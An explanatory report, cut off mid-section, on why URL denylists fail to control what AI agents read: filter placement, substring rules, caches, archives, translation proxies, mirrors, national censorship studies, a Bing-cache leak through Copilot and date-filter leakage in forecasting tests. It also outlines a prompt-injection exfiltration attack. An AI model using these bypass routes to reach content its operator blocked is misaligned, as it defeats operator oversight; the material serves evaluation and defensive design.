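# Why denylists struggle to control what information an AI agent can reach

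## What is a denylist, and what is it supposed to keep from an AI agent?

A denylist, or blocklist, is a list of network destinations that a computer system blocks while allowing all others. A destination can be a domain such as example.org, the full address (URL) of a single page, or the numerical IP address of a server. With an allowlist, the system allows only the destinations on the list. Schools, employers and governments used such lists to filter people's web traffic long before anyone applied them to AI.

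An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop. It might search the web, open a page or run a program, then use the result to choose its next step. Companies that build or test agents often want an agent to use the web but stay away from some part of it. A denylist is an easy way to try this. The operator lists the unwanted addresses, and software blocks requests to them. The agent may still learn what those addresses contain.

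In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) at the company Scale AI gave web-searching agents public test questions whose answers were available on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. They ran the agents with a denylist that excluded only Hugging Face from the search results, with an allowlist that permitted only Hugging Face, and with an empty allowlist, which left the agents no web access.

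### One question, four places for a list

Suppose a laboratory tests an agent by asking it for the melting point of an obscure compound. The answer key is at example.org/answers, and the laboratory wants to keep the agent from reading it.

An agent's search tool sends the agent's query to a search engine, which looks it up in an index, its stored collection of pages. The engine's operator can apply a denylist by deleting a page's entry from the index, so that no query will bring it up. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes this kind of screening for a research search model that covers about 200 million pages. Its developers removed every URL that contained an e-mail address or a credential, or whose host appeared on public lists of sites in categories such as adult content, malware and phishing. The screening took out 5.3 million URLs, or 2.6% of the total. They estimate that it would reduce the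 share of queries for which the model ranks the right page first from 59.6% to 58.7%. Most people who run agents can't screen an index this way, because they rent search from the company that owns it.

Each search result then comes back with a URL, a title, a date and content from the page, according to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for the search tool of its Claude models. In the basic version, every result goes into the model's context, the text it works from. A filter in the search tool can drop results before that happens, based on the query, the URLs and whatever text the engine returned.

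Next the agent picks a promising result and uses a fetch tool to get the whole page. The fetch tool's filter can check the URL before the download or the page's text after it. *Search2Skill* (2026), a study of how agents learn reusable skills, did both. It excluded common hosts of test data, such as Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, and had the fetch tool discard any page that contained the wording of the original question. Checking the text catches a copy at an unlisted address, provided that the copy keeps the wording.

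Many agents also have a command line, where a one-line program can download a page without using the search or fetch tool. Only a denylist at the network gateway, through which all of the agent's connections pass, covers that traffic. Operators usually put such a gateway around a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, programs and network an agent can use. But because nearly all web traffic is encrypted, the gateway can normally check only the domain of a request, not the path after it or the page that comes back, unless the operator sets it up to decrypt traffic.

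| Where the list sits | Query | Domain | Full URL | Page content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search index | No; removal comes before any query | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as the index stores it |
| Search tool's filter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only what the engine returns |
| Fetch tool's filter | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the download |
| Network gateway | Not normally | Yes | Only if it decrypts | Only if it decrypts |

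A list applied at one of these points has no effect at the others. Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* explains that in the version of Claude's desktop app that runs on other companies' servers, the model provider runs the search, while the sandbox's network allowlist governs fetching. Blocking example.org at the sandbox's edge therefore does not change a laboratory's search results. Anthropic also documents a blocklist that applies only inside the analysis sandbox of one of its apps, so the app itself can still check for updates at a Google storage domain that the sandbox blocks.

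Researchers ran into this by accident in the tests for *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026). They switched off web search in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but later found that a second search tool was still available through Codex's app connections. The logs showed attempts to call it in 15 of 8,424 runs (0.18%). Those runs were spread over five blocks of the experiment, and the researchers discarded all five blocks.

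### How a rule matches an address

The simplest denylist rule blocks a domain. An entry for example.org covers every page on that site and, in most tools, subdomains such as docs.example.org. A path rule blocks only part of a site, so an entry for example.org/answers covers that page and everything under it. A substring rule blocks any URL that contains a given string of characters.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Sonnet 5 prints two working substring denylists, one for the test Humanity's Last Exam and one for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. The software lowercases the URL and each entry, removes the forward slashes from both, and blocks the request if the URL contains any entry. The BrowseComp entries vary in precision, with one for all of Hugging Face, one for a single project folder on GitHub, one for a single news article, and one for the bare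 word "browsecomp", which blocks any URL containing it, on any site.

Substring rules match more addresses than domain rules, including some they were not meant to block. The list includes hf.co, the short domain of Hugging Face. That string also occurs in any address containing "hf.com", so the rule would refuse an unrelated site called examplehf.com. Blocking material that a rule was not meant to cover is usually called overblocking. For BrowseComp, Anthropic added a content rule that refuses any search result or page whose text contains the test's name. This would block an article that mentions BrowseComp in passing and gives nothing away, but allow a page that reprints a question and its answer without naming the test.

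Evaluators can also use the same patterns to monitor an agent without blocking it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) checks the URLs an agent retrieved against a table of patterns that covers the datasets section of Hugging Face, all of GitHub, study sites such as Course Hero, and the names of particular tests. A match marks the run as a possible leak. The agent still gets the page, so a bad pattern causes a false alarm without limiting what the agent can read.

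### What the main search tools offer

The large developers all provide a blocked-domain option, but the options differ in ways that matter in practice. Anthropic's *Server tools* says that a request to Claude can include an allowed list or a blocked list, but not both, and that each entry covers its subdomains. The search tool accepts entries with a path, but the fetch tool compares only domains, so an entry with a path never matches anything it fetches. If the laboratory blocks example.org/answers in both tools, the answer key disappears from the search results, but the fetch tool will still open it if its address appears elsewhere in the conversation. To prevent this, the laboratory has to block all of example.org.

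OpenAI allows up to 100 blocked or 100 allowed domains, again with subdomains included. Its tool can search, open a page and look for text within a page, and a developer can request the complete list of URLs that the model consulted. Developers can also turn off live web access, which limits the tool to cached or indexed results. An agent in that mode can still read a site's content without contacting the site.

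When a Gemini model uses Google Search, Google lets developers list domains to exclude from the results. The model may send several queries for one prompt.

It is less clear how reliably these options work. *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reported that blocked domains appeared among the listed sources in 13 of 213 test cases, and that the number varied between runs from 5 to 65. Another participant could not reproduce the problem, and the original poster did not see it again in two or three later runs. This is one person's report, and a domain's presence in the list of sources may not mean that its text reached the model. Still, the laboratory would do well to check the logs rather than rely on the setting alone.

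### Letting information in and sending data out

Operators also filter an agent's web access to keep it from sending private data out. Someone can plant instructions in a web page that lead an agent to take a password from its files, append it to a URL and request that URL. The request delivers the password to whoever owns the server, regardless of what page comes back.

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns of this risk and describes a defence. Claude can fetch only URLs that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in earlier search results. This does a lot to prevent outflow, since the agent can't compose a URL with a secret in it. It does much less against inflow, because search results keep supplying new URLs, any of which may lead to the melting point. Some of the same mechanisms apply to both problems, but a good solution to one can be a poor solution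 to the other. What follows concerns inflow, the information that reaches the agent.

### Opening a page and learning a fact

A denylist directly affects only whether the agent can open the answer key page, not whether it learns the answer, for example that the compound melts at 143 °C.

If the software enforcing a denylist works perfectly, an AI agent can't open any page on the list. But to guarantee that the agent doesn't learn a particular fact, the list would have to include every source from which the agent could get it. A single copy of the fact at an unlisted address is enough to defeat that guarantee. If one of the sources has no address, no list of addresses can provide the guarantee.

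F can reach the agent in four ways:

- **A retrieved page.** This may be P, or it may be a chemistry handbook, a forum post or a copy of P on another site.
- **Supplied files.** The operator may hand over the answer along with the task. NIST, the US standards institute, describes how agents on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, found information about later versions of the code in the project's own change history. They needed no web request for that.
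- **Trained memory.** The model may have met F in its training data. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the agents that Han and colleagues tested scored about the same with no search as with it.
- **Inference.** The agent may work F out from other facts, such as the melting points of related compounds.

A denylist acts on the first of these and on none of the others.

### Four aims, and how much each one asks of the list

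How much this matters depends on the operator's goal. An operator who wants to avoid malicious pages is concerned with destinations, because the harm comes from contact with a particular site, which may serve malware or carry planted instructions. The public lists behind the *Octen-WebGR* screening exist for this purpose. They will always miss new sites, but blocking a listed site prevents the harm that contact with it would cause.

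Respecting publishers' wishes is also largely a matter of which sites an agent visits. A publisher can use a file called robots.txt to state which parts of a site automated programs should not visit, and Anthropic reports that the crawler it uses to collect training data follows these files. An operator can similarly keep an agent off a publisher's site by putting its domain on a denylist. The agent may still find the publisher's article where someone else has reposted it. Whether that goes against the publisher's wishes depends on whether the publisher objected to the visits or to the use of the text.

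Test answers are harder to handle with a denylist. Our imaginary laboratory is happy for the agent to find the melting point in a handbook or derive it, but doesn't want the agent to copy it from the answer key or from anything based on the key. Han and colleagues similarly count a search as contaminated when it turns up clues that derive from the test itself. A denylist can only approximate this distinction, because material derived from a test can sit on any site, next to pages the agent is allowed to read.

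The most demanding aim is to withhold dangerous knowledge, such as the steps for making a pathogen more transmissible. Here the operator wants to keep the agent from having the knowledge at all, however it gets it. Blocking a request achieves very little if the agent then reads the same steps at another address, finds them in a file, remembers them or works them out.

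## How does a blocked page stay readable through caches, archives, mirrors and translation services?

An agent that can't open example.org/answers may still be able to read the same page elsewhere, because many services store copies of pages or fetch them on request. Search engines have long kept caches, which are copies of the pages they index. Web archives save dated copies so people can see what a page looked like years ago. Translation services download a page and return it in another language. A mirror is a full copy that someone has put on a different server.

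Caches, archives, mirrors and translation services all get past a denylist in the same way. The agent sends its request to the address of the service or copy, which isn't on the denylist, so the software that enforces the list allows it. If the page has to be fetched from example.org, the service fetches it from its own computers, outside the laboratory's network. If the agent used a translation site, the laboratory's logs would show a visit to that site but none to the answer key.

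People who filter the web have known about this problem for more than twenty years. In 2002 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania ruled on a law that required American public libraries to filter their internet access. Its findings describe "loophole" sites, the trade's term for sites that delivered a page under a different URL from the one on the filtering company's list. The court included caches, translation sites and anonymizers, which fetch pages for people who want to hide their own address. Filtering companies often blocked these services outright, which also blocked many harmless pages.

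Around the same time, the district government of Düsseldorf ordered German internet providers to block several American-hosted sites, including two neo-Nazi ones. Dornseif (2003), in *Government mandated blocking of foreign Web content*, described how a provider could drop traffic to a site's IP address, give false answers when a customer's computer looked up the site's name, or pass all web traffic through a filtering server. A mirror got round all three methods, and Dornseif judged that the Internet Archive, which keeps old versions of pages, would too. A site's owner could also register more domain names for the same server, which got round false lookups and filtering servers but not a block on the IP address. One of the neo-Nazi sites was available under at least 17 other names, several imitating German ministries.

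Dornseif thought it wrong to call blocking easy to circumvent, since most of the methods were technically complex, a burden to the user or dependent on someone else's help. Google refreshed its cached copies only every few weeks. Translation services often required several extra steps for every page, and some couldn't handle logins or pages that a server generates on request. To use a mirror, readers first had to learn its address from somewhere.

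Most of those inconveniences affect a person using a browser. An agent that makes dozens of requests during a task loses little by making one more, and its search tool may list a mirror next to the original. But the technical limits still apply to the agent, so there may be no copy if the laboratory put its answer key online yesterday or keeps it behind a login.

### China's filter on Google's cache

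*Google Search & Cache Filtering Behind China's Great Firewall* (2004) reports a detailed test of China's national filter against cached pages by the OpenNet Initiative, a partnership of research centres at the universities of Toronto, Harvard and Cambridge. At the time, Google's search results included a "cached" link. A reader who clicked it connected only to Google, which returned its own stored copy of the page, so people in China could use the link to read sites their government blocked.

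The Chinese government had already blocked all of Google in September 2002, but it soon restored access. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin later suggested that popular demand had forced it to do so. By 2004 people in China could reach Google but not its cache, and the researchers wanted to know how the filter blocked the cache without blocking the rest of the site.

Researchers connected to 37 Google servers, each with its own IP address, from 11 remote computers on four backbone networks in China and from a testing facility in Toronto. Every server was accessible from China, but the connection broke when they requested a cached page from one of them. The filter therefore couldn't be blocking by Google's IP addresses or domain name, because these were the same in both cases.

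The trigger was the text "search?q=cache", which occurred in every ordinary request for a page from Google's cache. Equipment on the Chinese network scanned outgoing requests for this text and, when it found a match, sent the user's computer a reset, a short message that ends a connection. The same text in the body of a web page had no effect.

This rule could block unrelated requests and miss requests for cached pages. The researchers sent a request containing the string to a server at the Citizen Lab, the project's Toronto partner, and the filter broke the connection even though the server was unrelated to Google. When they added an ampersand to the middle of the string, it no longer matched the rule, but Google's servers ignored the extra character and still returned the cached page. A Chinese-language guide to getting round the filter had circulated since 2003.

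The filter also covered only Google's cache. Yahoo and Gigablast, a smaller search engine, ran their own caches, and requests for those contained slightly different text, which China did not filter. The OpenNet Initiative took this as a sign that the authorities had targeted Google specifically.

A separate Chinese rule made up for some of this by scanning requests for banned words, such as "falun", from the name of the Falun Gong religious movement. Google's request for a cached page included the page's original address, so a request for the cached copy of falundafa.org contained "falun", and the filter stopped it even with the extra ampersand. Yahoo's requests had the same weakness. Gigablast's requests didn't include the original address, so readers could open the cached copy of any blocked site that came up in the results.

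The Chinese authorities evidently wanted people to be able to use Google but not its cached copies of blocked pages. A list of addresses can't block one without the other, since both come from the same servers. The authorities had to inspect the contents of each request instead, which worked only when the request contained the name of the blocked page or wording specific to the cache. Each new service that wrote its requests differently would have needed its own rule.

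### Looking inside requests and pages

Syria's government filtered the whole country's traffic in a similar way. *Censorship in the Wild* (2014) analysed leaked logs from the filtering equipment, dating from the summer of 2011. It identified 105 domains that the filter appeared to block completely and five keywords that it blocked anywhere in a URL. Four of the five had to do with tools for evading censorship. The word "proxy", the general term for a server that fetches pages on someone's behalf, accounted for 3,954,795 requests, or 53.6% of all those the filter refused.

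Many of those requests had nothing to do with evasion. Google's browser toolbar used an address containing "tbproxy", which accounted for 4.85% of the refused requests in a sample of the logs. Facebook's "Like" button, embedded in other websites, also used addresses containing "proxy". The filter never refused a request to 92.7% of the 821 hosts that a commercial database classed as anonymizers. These hosts were mostly obscure and received only a quarter of the traffic to anonymizers, so the rule had some effect on the popular ones. But software whose addresses didn't contain "proxy" got through.

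The Syrian logs also show that a rule can miss the page it names. The censors had listed the Facebook page of the "Syrian Revolution" movement by its exact address, so the rule didn't match requests with additional parameters at the end. Facebook's own software generates parameters of this kind, so users could get past the filter without trying to. The filter refused 1,461 requests for the page and allowed 891.

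A censor can also filter the page that comes back, as China did for a time. Park and Crandall (2010), in *Empirical Study of a National-Scale Distributed Intrusion Detection System*, tested this filtering from 47 locations in the country between August 2008 and August 2009. When the filter found a banned word in a page and tried to break the connection, it succeeded less than 51% of the time. A request usually fits into a single packet of data at the start of a connection, so a filter can read it and respond immediately. A page arrives in many packets, and by the time the filter had found the word and sent its reset, the reader's computer had often already received later packets. China stopped filtering pages on most routes between August 2008 and January 2009 but continued to filter requests. Park and Crandall think the low success rate was probably one reason.

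The laboratory is in a much better position than a national censor to filter pages by their text. Its fetch tool can check the whole page before passing any of it to the model, so it doesn't have to catch banned text while the page is still being delivered. China's experience is a warning about filters in the middle of someone else's network, but it isn't evidence against checking pages inside the tool.

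### What an archive's address contains

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which opened in 2001, saves pages periodically and on request. According to *Understanding Web Archiving Services and Their (Mis)Use on Social Media* (2018), the address of each saved copy consists of the archive's domain, the time of the snapshot and then the full URL of the original page. Another service, archive.is, saves pages on request and gives each copy a short address with a five-character code that doesn't identify the source.

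A rule against the domain example.org matches neither the Wayback Machine's copy nor the one at archive.is, because both are on an archive's domain. A substring rule for "example.org", like those Anthropic uses for its tests, blocks the Wayback Machine's copy but not the one at archive.is. To block that copy by address alone, the laboratory would have to know the code in its URL or block the whole archive.

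Whether an archive has a copy depends on the page. For *How Much of the Web Is Archived?*, Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues (2012) sampled URLs from two link-sharing services, a web directory and search engine indexes, and checked public archives for them. Depending on the sample, between 35% and 90% had at least one archived copy, and between 8% and 63% had more than ten. No more than 31.3% of the URLs were archived more than once a month. These figures are old and a poor guide to coverage in 2026, but it is plausible that pages people link to and share are still likely to have copies, and that a copy may well be out of date. An old copy won't contain today's news, but it is adequate for looking up a fact that doesn't change, such as a melting point.

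The OpenNet Initiative systematically tested which copies in Google's cache a national filter let through, but nobody seems to have done the same for archives. Dornseif reasoned from how the Internet Archive works, and his conclusion is hard to fault on that basis. It shows that a filter that doesn't cover the archive will miss the copies in it, but it doesn't show how many filters cover the archive.

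### Translation services as intermediaries

A translation service acts as a proxy when it fetches a whole page and returns the translation from its own domain. Google serves these pages from translate.goog and puts the original site's name in the hostname, with hyphens in place of dots, so a page from example.org appears under example-org.translate.goog. A domain rule for example.org doesn't match that hostname, and neither does a simple substring rule, because the hostname no longer contains "example.org".

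A reader can end up on such a page without looking for it. According to Google's documentation for website owners, Google may translate search results into any of 21 languages, and a user who clicks a translated title gets a machine-translated page with an option to see the original. Slator, which covers the translation industry, notes that site owners who don't want this have to opt out. Google began sending some searchers to translated pages in November 2021, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Investigating Search Clicks Leading To Translated Results* (2025). A user with a Vietnamese display language prompted that article by complaining that clicking on English results took them to Google Translate, although they hadn't asked for it and couldn't turn it off. Google said it was investigating.

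Google also says that it doesn't host any translated pages, and that opening one is no different from opening the original result through Google Translate. This doesn't help a denylist, because the request still goes to a Google address and the text of the page still comes back. Google describes the feature for people who search on phones and computers, so an agent whose operator buys search results through an API may never receive such a link. An agent with a full browser is more likely to receive one.

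As with archives, the mechanism is well documented, but its success against real censors isn't. Most available reports are about governments blocking a translation service outright. GreatFire's *Google disrupted prior to Tiananmen Anniversary*, a 2014 post by a group that monitors Chinese censorship, reported that China had begun disrupting nearly all Google products, including Google Translate, in the days before the anniversary. A mainland version of Translate was later available until Google suspended it in October 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that visitors then found a picture of a search bar and a link to Google's Hong Kong site, which China blocks. Some Chinese applications that had relied on Google for translation had problems as a result.

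How well a rule that matches URL text works therefore depends on how each service writes its addresses. The table shows this for a copy of the laboratory's answer key.

| Copy | How the original address appears in the request | Rule for the domain example.org | Rule for any URL containing "example.org" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cache, as of 2004 | In full | No match | Match |
| Gigablast's cache, as of 2004 | Not at all | No match | No match |
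| Wayback Machine | In full | No match | Match |
| archive.is short link | Not at all | No match | No match |
| Google's translation proxy | With hyphens for dots | No match | No match |

### Mirrors and content delivery networks

In its post, GreatFire also announced mirrors that it called unblockable. The group had copied several sites that China blocked, including China Digital Times and its own FreeWeibo, a collection of posts that censors had removed from the social network Sina Weibo. It put the copies on servers belonging to Microsoft, Amazon and GitHub, which companies all over China relied on for their daily business. GreatFire argued that the government couldn't block the mirrors without also blocking those services and doing serious economic damage. It called this approach "collateral freedom".

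Content delivery networks raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. They store copies of their customers' pages on servers around the world, so that each reader gets them from a nearby machine. In 2015 Akamai, then the largest, had more than 170,000 servers in 102 countries and delivered nearly 30% of all web traffic. One server may hold pages from many unrelated customers, and the network may send a reader to a different server from one minute to the next. Blocking a server's IP address therefore cuts off other customers' pages and doesn't reliably cut off the intended page.

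In *CacheBrowser*, Holowczak and Houmansadr (2015) measured how China blocked pages on content delivery networks. They collected a list of blocked web addresses on these networks and tested them from a computer inside the country. For each, they checked whether looking up the site's name gave the correct IP address. They also found the correct IP address from outside China and tried to connect to it from the Chinese computer without the lookup.

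Researchers found no content delivery server whose IP address China blocked. For most of the blocked sites, the Chinese network returned a false address when a computer looked up the name. A reader who already had a correct address could still get the page, as long as encryption kept the filter from reading the URL. The researchers built a program that used this method to open blocked sites such as Facebook from China.

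Akamai was a partial exception. It was the only foreign provider in the study with servers in China, and those servers refused to deliver forbidden pages. Its servers in other countries delivered the same pages to the same computer in China. The researchers found no sign of such self-censorship at five other foreign providers. The three Chinese providers they looked at complied fully with the government's rules and presumably didn't host forbidden sites.

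These measurements also contradict GreatFire's claim that its mirrors were unblockable, since many of the blocked addresses on the researchers' list were GreatFire's own mirrors. China blocked them by falsifying lookups of their names, and sometimes it accepted the damage that GreatFire had expected to deter it. To block a mirror of FreeWeibo on the delivery network EdgeCast, it falsified lookups for the provider's entire domain. In November 2014 this cut off some of EdgeCast's other customers, including HSBC's banking website. A similar block on an Akamai domain, aimed at a download page for a censorship-evasion tool, broke parts of a Japanese travel site.

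Holowczak and Houmansadr concluded that a censor can't block encrypted pages on a delivery network without the provider's help. But their own examples suggest that a censor can block those pages without help by blocking the whole domain and whatever else is on it. The study also relied on a single computer in China and is more than ten years old.

An AI laboratory would run into only part of this problem. When example.org uses a content delivery network, its pages normally still appear under the name example.org, so a rule for that domain in the search tool, the fetch tool or the gateway still works, although a list of IP addresses would not. A copy of the answer key in rented cloud storage is harder to block because it appears under the storage provider's domain. The laboratory can block the copy's URL, if it knows it, or block the provider's whole domain, which would also cut the agent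 off from any datasets, manuals and software packages it might need from there.

### Stored copies that only an assistant can read

Google retired its public cache in 2024, so people can no longer open Google's stored copy of a page from a search result, which was the route the OpenNet Initiative tested. But search engines still have to store information about the pages they index, and AI assistants now draw on it. OpenAI's search tool relies entirely on this stored information when a developer turns off live web access.

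Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) describes a cache that Microsoft closed to people but left open to an AI assistant. In August 2024, Lasso, a security firm, came across a claim that ChatGPT was exposing private code from GitHub. The project had once been public, but its owner had since made it private. Anyone who tried to open it on GitHub got a "not found" error, but Microsoft's search engine, Bing, still had its pages in the index. Lasso then found that Bing had also indexed one of its own private projects, which someone had briefly made public by mistake.

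It asked two AI assistants about that project. ChatGPT sometimes confirmed that the project existed but produced none of its contents. Microsoft's Copilot returned actual data from the period when the project was public. Both assistants drew on Bing, so what they could reveal depended on how much of the stored copy Bing passed to them, as well as on whether the page was in the index.

Lasso used a public record of GitHub activity to list organisations' projects that had been public at some point in 2024. It checked which of them now returned an error, searched for those on Bing and downloaded any cached pages. This gave material from 20,580 projects and 16,290 organisations, including more than 300 passwords, keys and other credentials. Lasso extracted those pages from Bing's cache and describes only a few attempts to get a project's contents out of Copilot itself, so its evidence doesn't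 fully support the statement in TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot* that more than 20,000 projects could still be accessed through Copilot.

Lasso (2025) says in a press release that it notified Microsoft in November 2024, and that Microsoft restricted public access to Bing's cache in January 2025. Microsoft rated the problem as low severity and considered the caching acceptable, but it removed the "cached" link from Bing's results and disabled the domain that served the copies, so people could no longer read them. On January 14, after the change, Lasso asked Copilot about a different project, a tool for getting round the safeguards on Microsoft's AI services. Copilot still produced code from the project, even though GitHub had taken it down and Microsoft was suing the people behind it.

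Lasso sells security products for AI systems and has an interest in alarming findings, and Microsoft may have changed Copilot since. Even so, the case shows that an agent can receive a page's text by a route that no filter on its own requests can block. Copilot got the text from inside the search service, without having to contact GitHub, where the project no longer existed, or the cache's public domain, which Microsoft had switched off. If the laboratory's answer key had been public for a week before someone noticed, taking it down and blocking example.org at the network gateway would not remove a copy held by the search service. A filter in the search tool could still remove that copy from the results, but only if the search service returns the original URL with the text.

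### One paper on seven hosts

Most copies exist because authors, publishers and indexing sites post the same text in several places to help people find it. For example, a single web search for the title of *Search-Time Data Contamination*, the study by Han and colleagues that opened this report, returned the paper or its abstract on seven hosts: arxiv.org, neurips.cc, static.scale.com, labs.scale.com, aitopics.org, emergentmind.com and newx.sg.

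Suppose an operator tries to keep an agent from reading this paper by blocking arxiv.org, where most researchers would look first. The paper is still available from six of the seven hosts. Blocking Scale AI's domain, scale.com, as well would remove two more and leave four. All seven hosts appear in the results of the same search, so the agent doesn't have to look specifically for a copy, and none of these sites is meant to evade filters.

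Some copies reveal more than others, so whether a copy defeats the block depends on what the operator wants to withhold. The abstract gives the paper's headline figure, that agents found the answers on Hugging Face to about 3% of test questions, so an agent can learn it from the conference's page at neurips.cc. The details of the experiments are only in the full paper. If arxiv.org is blocked, an agent can still get the full paper from Scale AI's file server, and the abstract page on labs.scale.com links to it. The same search turned up the experiment logs that Han and colleagues keep on Hugging Face, although visitors must share contact information before opening them.

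Checking the text of each page would work better than a list of hosts, but the text to match needs to be chosen carefully. The abstract on arxiv.org opens with a sentence about what data contamination "traditionally" refers to. In the version at neurips.cc, Han and colleagues dropped that word and shortened the rest of the sentence. A filter that looked for the arXiv opening would therefore miss the conference version, while one that looked for the title would block both versions and every page that only cites the paper.

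## How much of a blocked page leaks through search results and pages that mention it?

Even if the laboratory has found and blocked every full copy of its answer key, the agent may still come across parts of it. A search for the compound might return a result titled "Answer key: melting points" with a snippet (the short extract that search engines show with each result) that reads "Q14: 143 °C". Unless the search tool also blocks example.org, this text reaches the model without the agent opening the page. The URL can also reveal some of the page's content, because many sites build their URLs from a page's date and headline.

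A block in the search tool removes the whole result, including its title, snippet and URL, but it doesn't affect other people's pages that repeat part of the key. A forum post might quote one line of it, or a news site might republish a blocked article from another outlet. A box of related links beside an unrelated article might include a headline that contains the answer. Another chemist might have independently measured the same compound and published the result. The agent can also learn from what is missing. If a site lists every known compound of this type that melts above 200 °C, and this one isn't on the list, it probably melts at 200 °C or below.

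The most detailed measurements of such leaks come from people who were trying to keep out information from after a certain date.

### Forecasting tests and date filters

Researchers often test how well AI models forecast by asking about events that have already happened, so they don't have to wait months for the outcome. For the test to be fair, the model may only read material from before a cutoff date. Many researchers enforce this with a search engine's date filter, which is supposed to exclude later pages.

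El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well search engines' date filters work. They collected 393 questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes from 2021 to 2025. One was whether another country would join NATO before 2024. Each question's cutoff was the day it opened. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries per question, and the researchers ran them on Google and DuckDuckGo with the date filters on. They downloaded about 100 pages per question from each search engine, for a total of 38,879 from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo. DuckDuckGo returned usable results for only 389 of the questions.

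They then had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, compare each page with the question and its correct answer. The model scored the page from 0 to 4 according to how much its information from after the cutoff gave away. A score of 0 meant that the page had no such information or none that mattered.

| Score | What the later information does | Google: questions with at least one page at this score or higher | DuckDuckGo: the same |
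|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concerns the topic but doesn't help with the answer | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 | Gives a weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 | Gives strong evidence, or settles part of the question | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | Reveals the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

These percentages are high partly because the researchers downloaded so many pages. A question counts as leaked if just one of about 100 pages reveals the answer, so an agent that reads five pages would encounter a leak less often. But about a third of the individual pages contained some later information (33.2% for Google and 34.5% for DuckDuckGo).

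The model's scores seem reliable enough for this purpose. Two people also scored 134 of the pages, and the model gave the same score 76.1% of the time, counting 0 and 1 as equal because neither helps a forecaster. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

A date filter selects pages by date and a denylist selects them by address, but both ignore what the page contains. A page with an early date can therefore contain a later fact, and a page at an allowed address can contain a fact from a blocked one. The percentages for date filters don't apply to denylists, because they depend on how often websites update old pages, while leaks past a denylist depend on how often other sites repeat what is on the blocked page.

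### Four ways the answers got through

The researchers identified four ways in which later information got past the filters, and gave an example of each.

Some pages had changed since they first appeared. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The filtered search returned a database of North Korean missile launches that went online in 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023. More than 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with about 27% for questions from 2025, probably because older pages have had more time to pick up such additions. An operator with a denylist has a similar problem when someone adds the answer to an allowed page after the operator has checked it.

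Other pages had later information next to the article. For the same missile question, the search returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing from after the cutoff, but a box of related articles on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023, which answered the question. Boxes like this could defeat a denylist in the same way, by showing a blocked page's headline on an allowed page.

Dates on the pages themselves could also be wrong. For the NATO question, the search returned a page from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The page was labeled as last updated in 2020, but its text mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A researcher who checked the stated date of every downloaded page would have missed the error.

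The fourth kind of leak came from missing information. One question, from October 2021, was whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025. It didn't mention a war, so a model could reasonably conclude that there hadn't been one. The researchers never scored such pages above 3, because a timeline can leave things out by mistake.

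In this case, the URL alone could have ruled the page out, since it contains "2025/06". But leaks of this kind are generally the hardest to filter, because the laboratory's fetch tool can search a page for the wording of the answer key but can't detect that an entry is missing.

### How much the leaked pages helped

El Lahib and colleagues tested whether leaks affect forecasts, using 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after gpt-oss-120b's training data ended. They gave the model different sets of the pages from Google and asked it for the probability that each event would happen.

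They graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The table gives the average score over all 93 questions.

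| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 |
| Score 0 only (no later information) | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

On average, the model did barely better than a coin toss without any pages, and more than 70 clean pages per question didn't help. Fewer than five leaked pages per question cut its error score by more than half. The median error was about 32 percentage points with clean pages and about 12 with pages that scored 3 or 4.

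The model did slightly worse when given only the pages that revealed the answer. The researchers think the additional pages helped by confirming what the others reported, which made the model less likely to answer wrongly after misreading a single page. The instructions may also have hurt its performance. They included a statement that the conditions for a "yes" had not yet been met, which could have led the model to discount a page reporting that the event had happened.

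The experiment probably overstates how much leaks would improve forecasts across all questions, because it tested only 93 questions chosen for having at least one page that revealed the answer. The same model judged the pages and made the forecasts. If it wrongly took a page to support the correct answer while judging, it might well have made the same mistake while forecasting, which would have made the leak look more useful than it was. But when judging very long pages, the model saw only selected passages, so it may have missed some leaks.

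### Leaks from search results alone

The model in that experiment read text from the pages themselves. Measuring how much leaks through search results alone would require a model that can search but can't open any pages. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan et al., 2026) tested models under this restriction. Each model could make up to four searches per attempt, and each search returned five results with snippets.

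Four models answered the same 300 questions about past events under three conditions: no search, search with a date filter, and search with both a date filter and a content filter. The content filter was another AI model that checked each result's title, URL, date and snippet, and removed any result that seemed to contain information from after the cutoff. It had no access to the question or the answer. Both search conditions used the same saved results, so differences between them came from the content filter and not from changes in the web.

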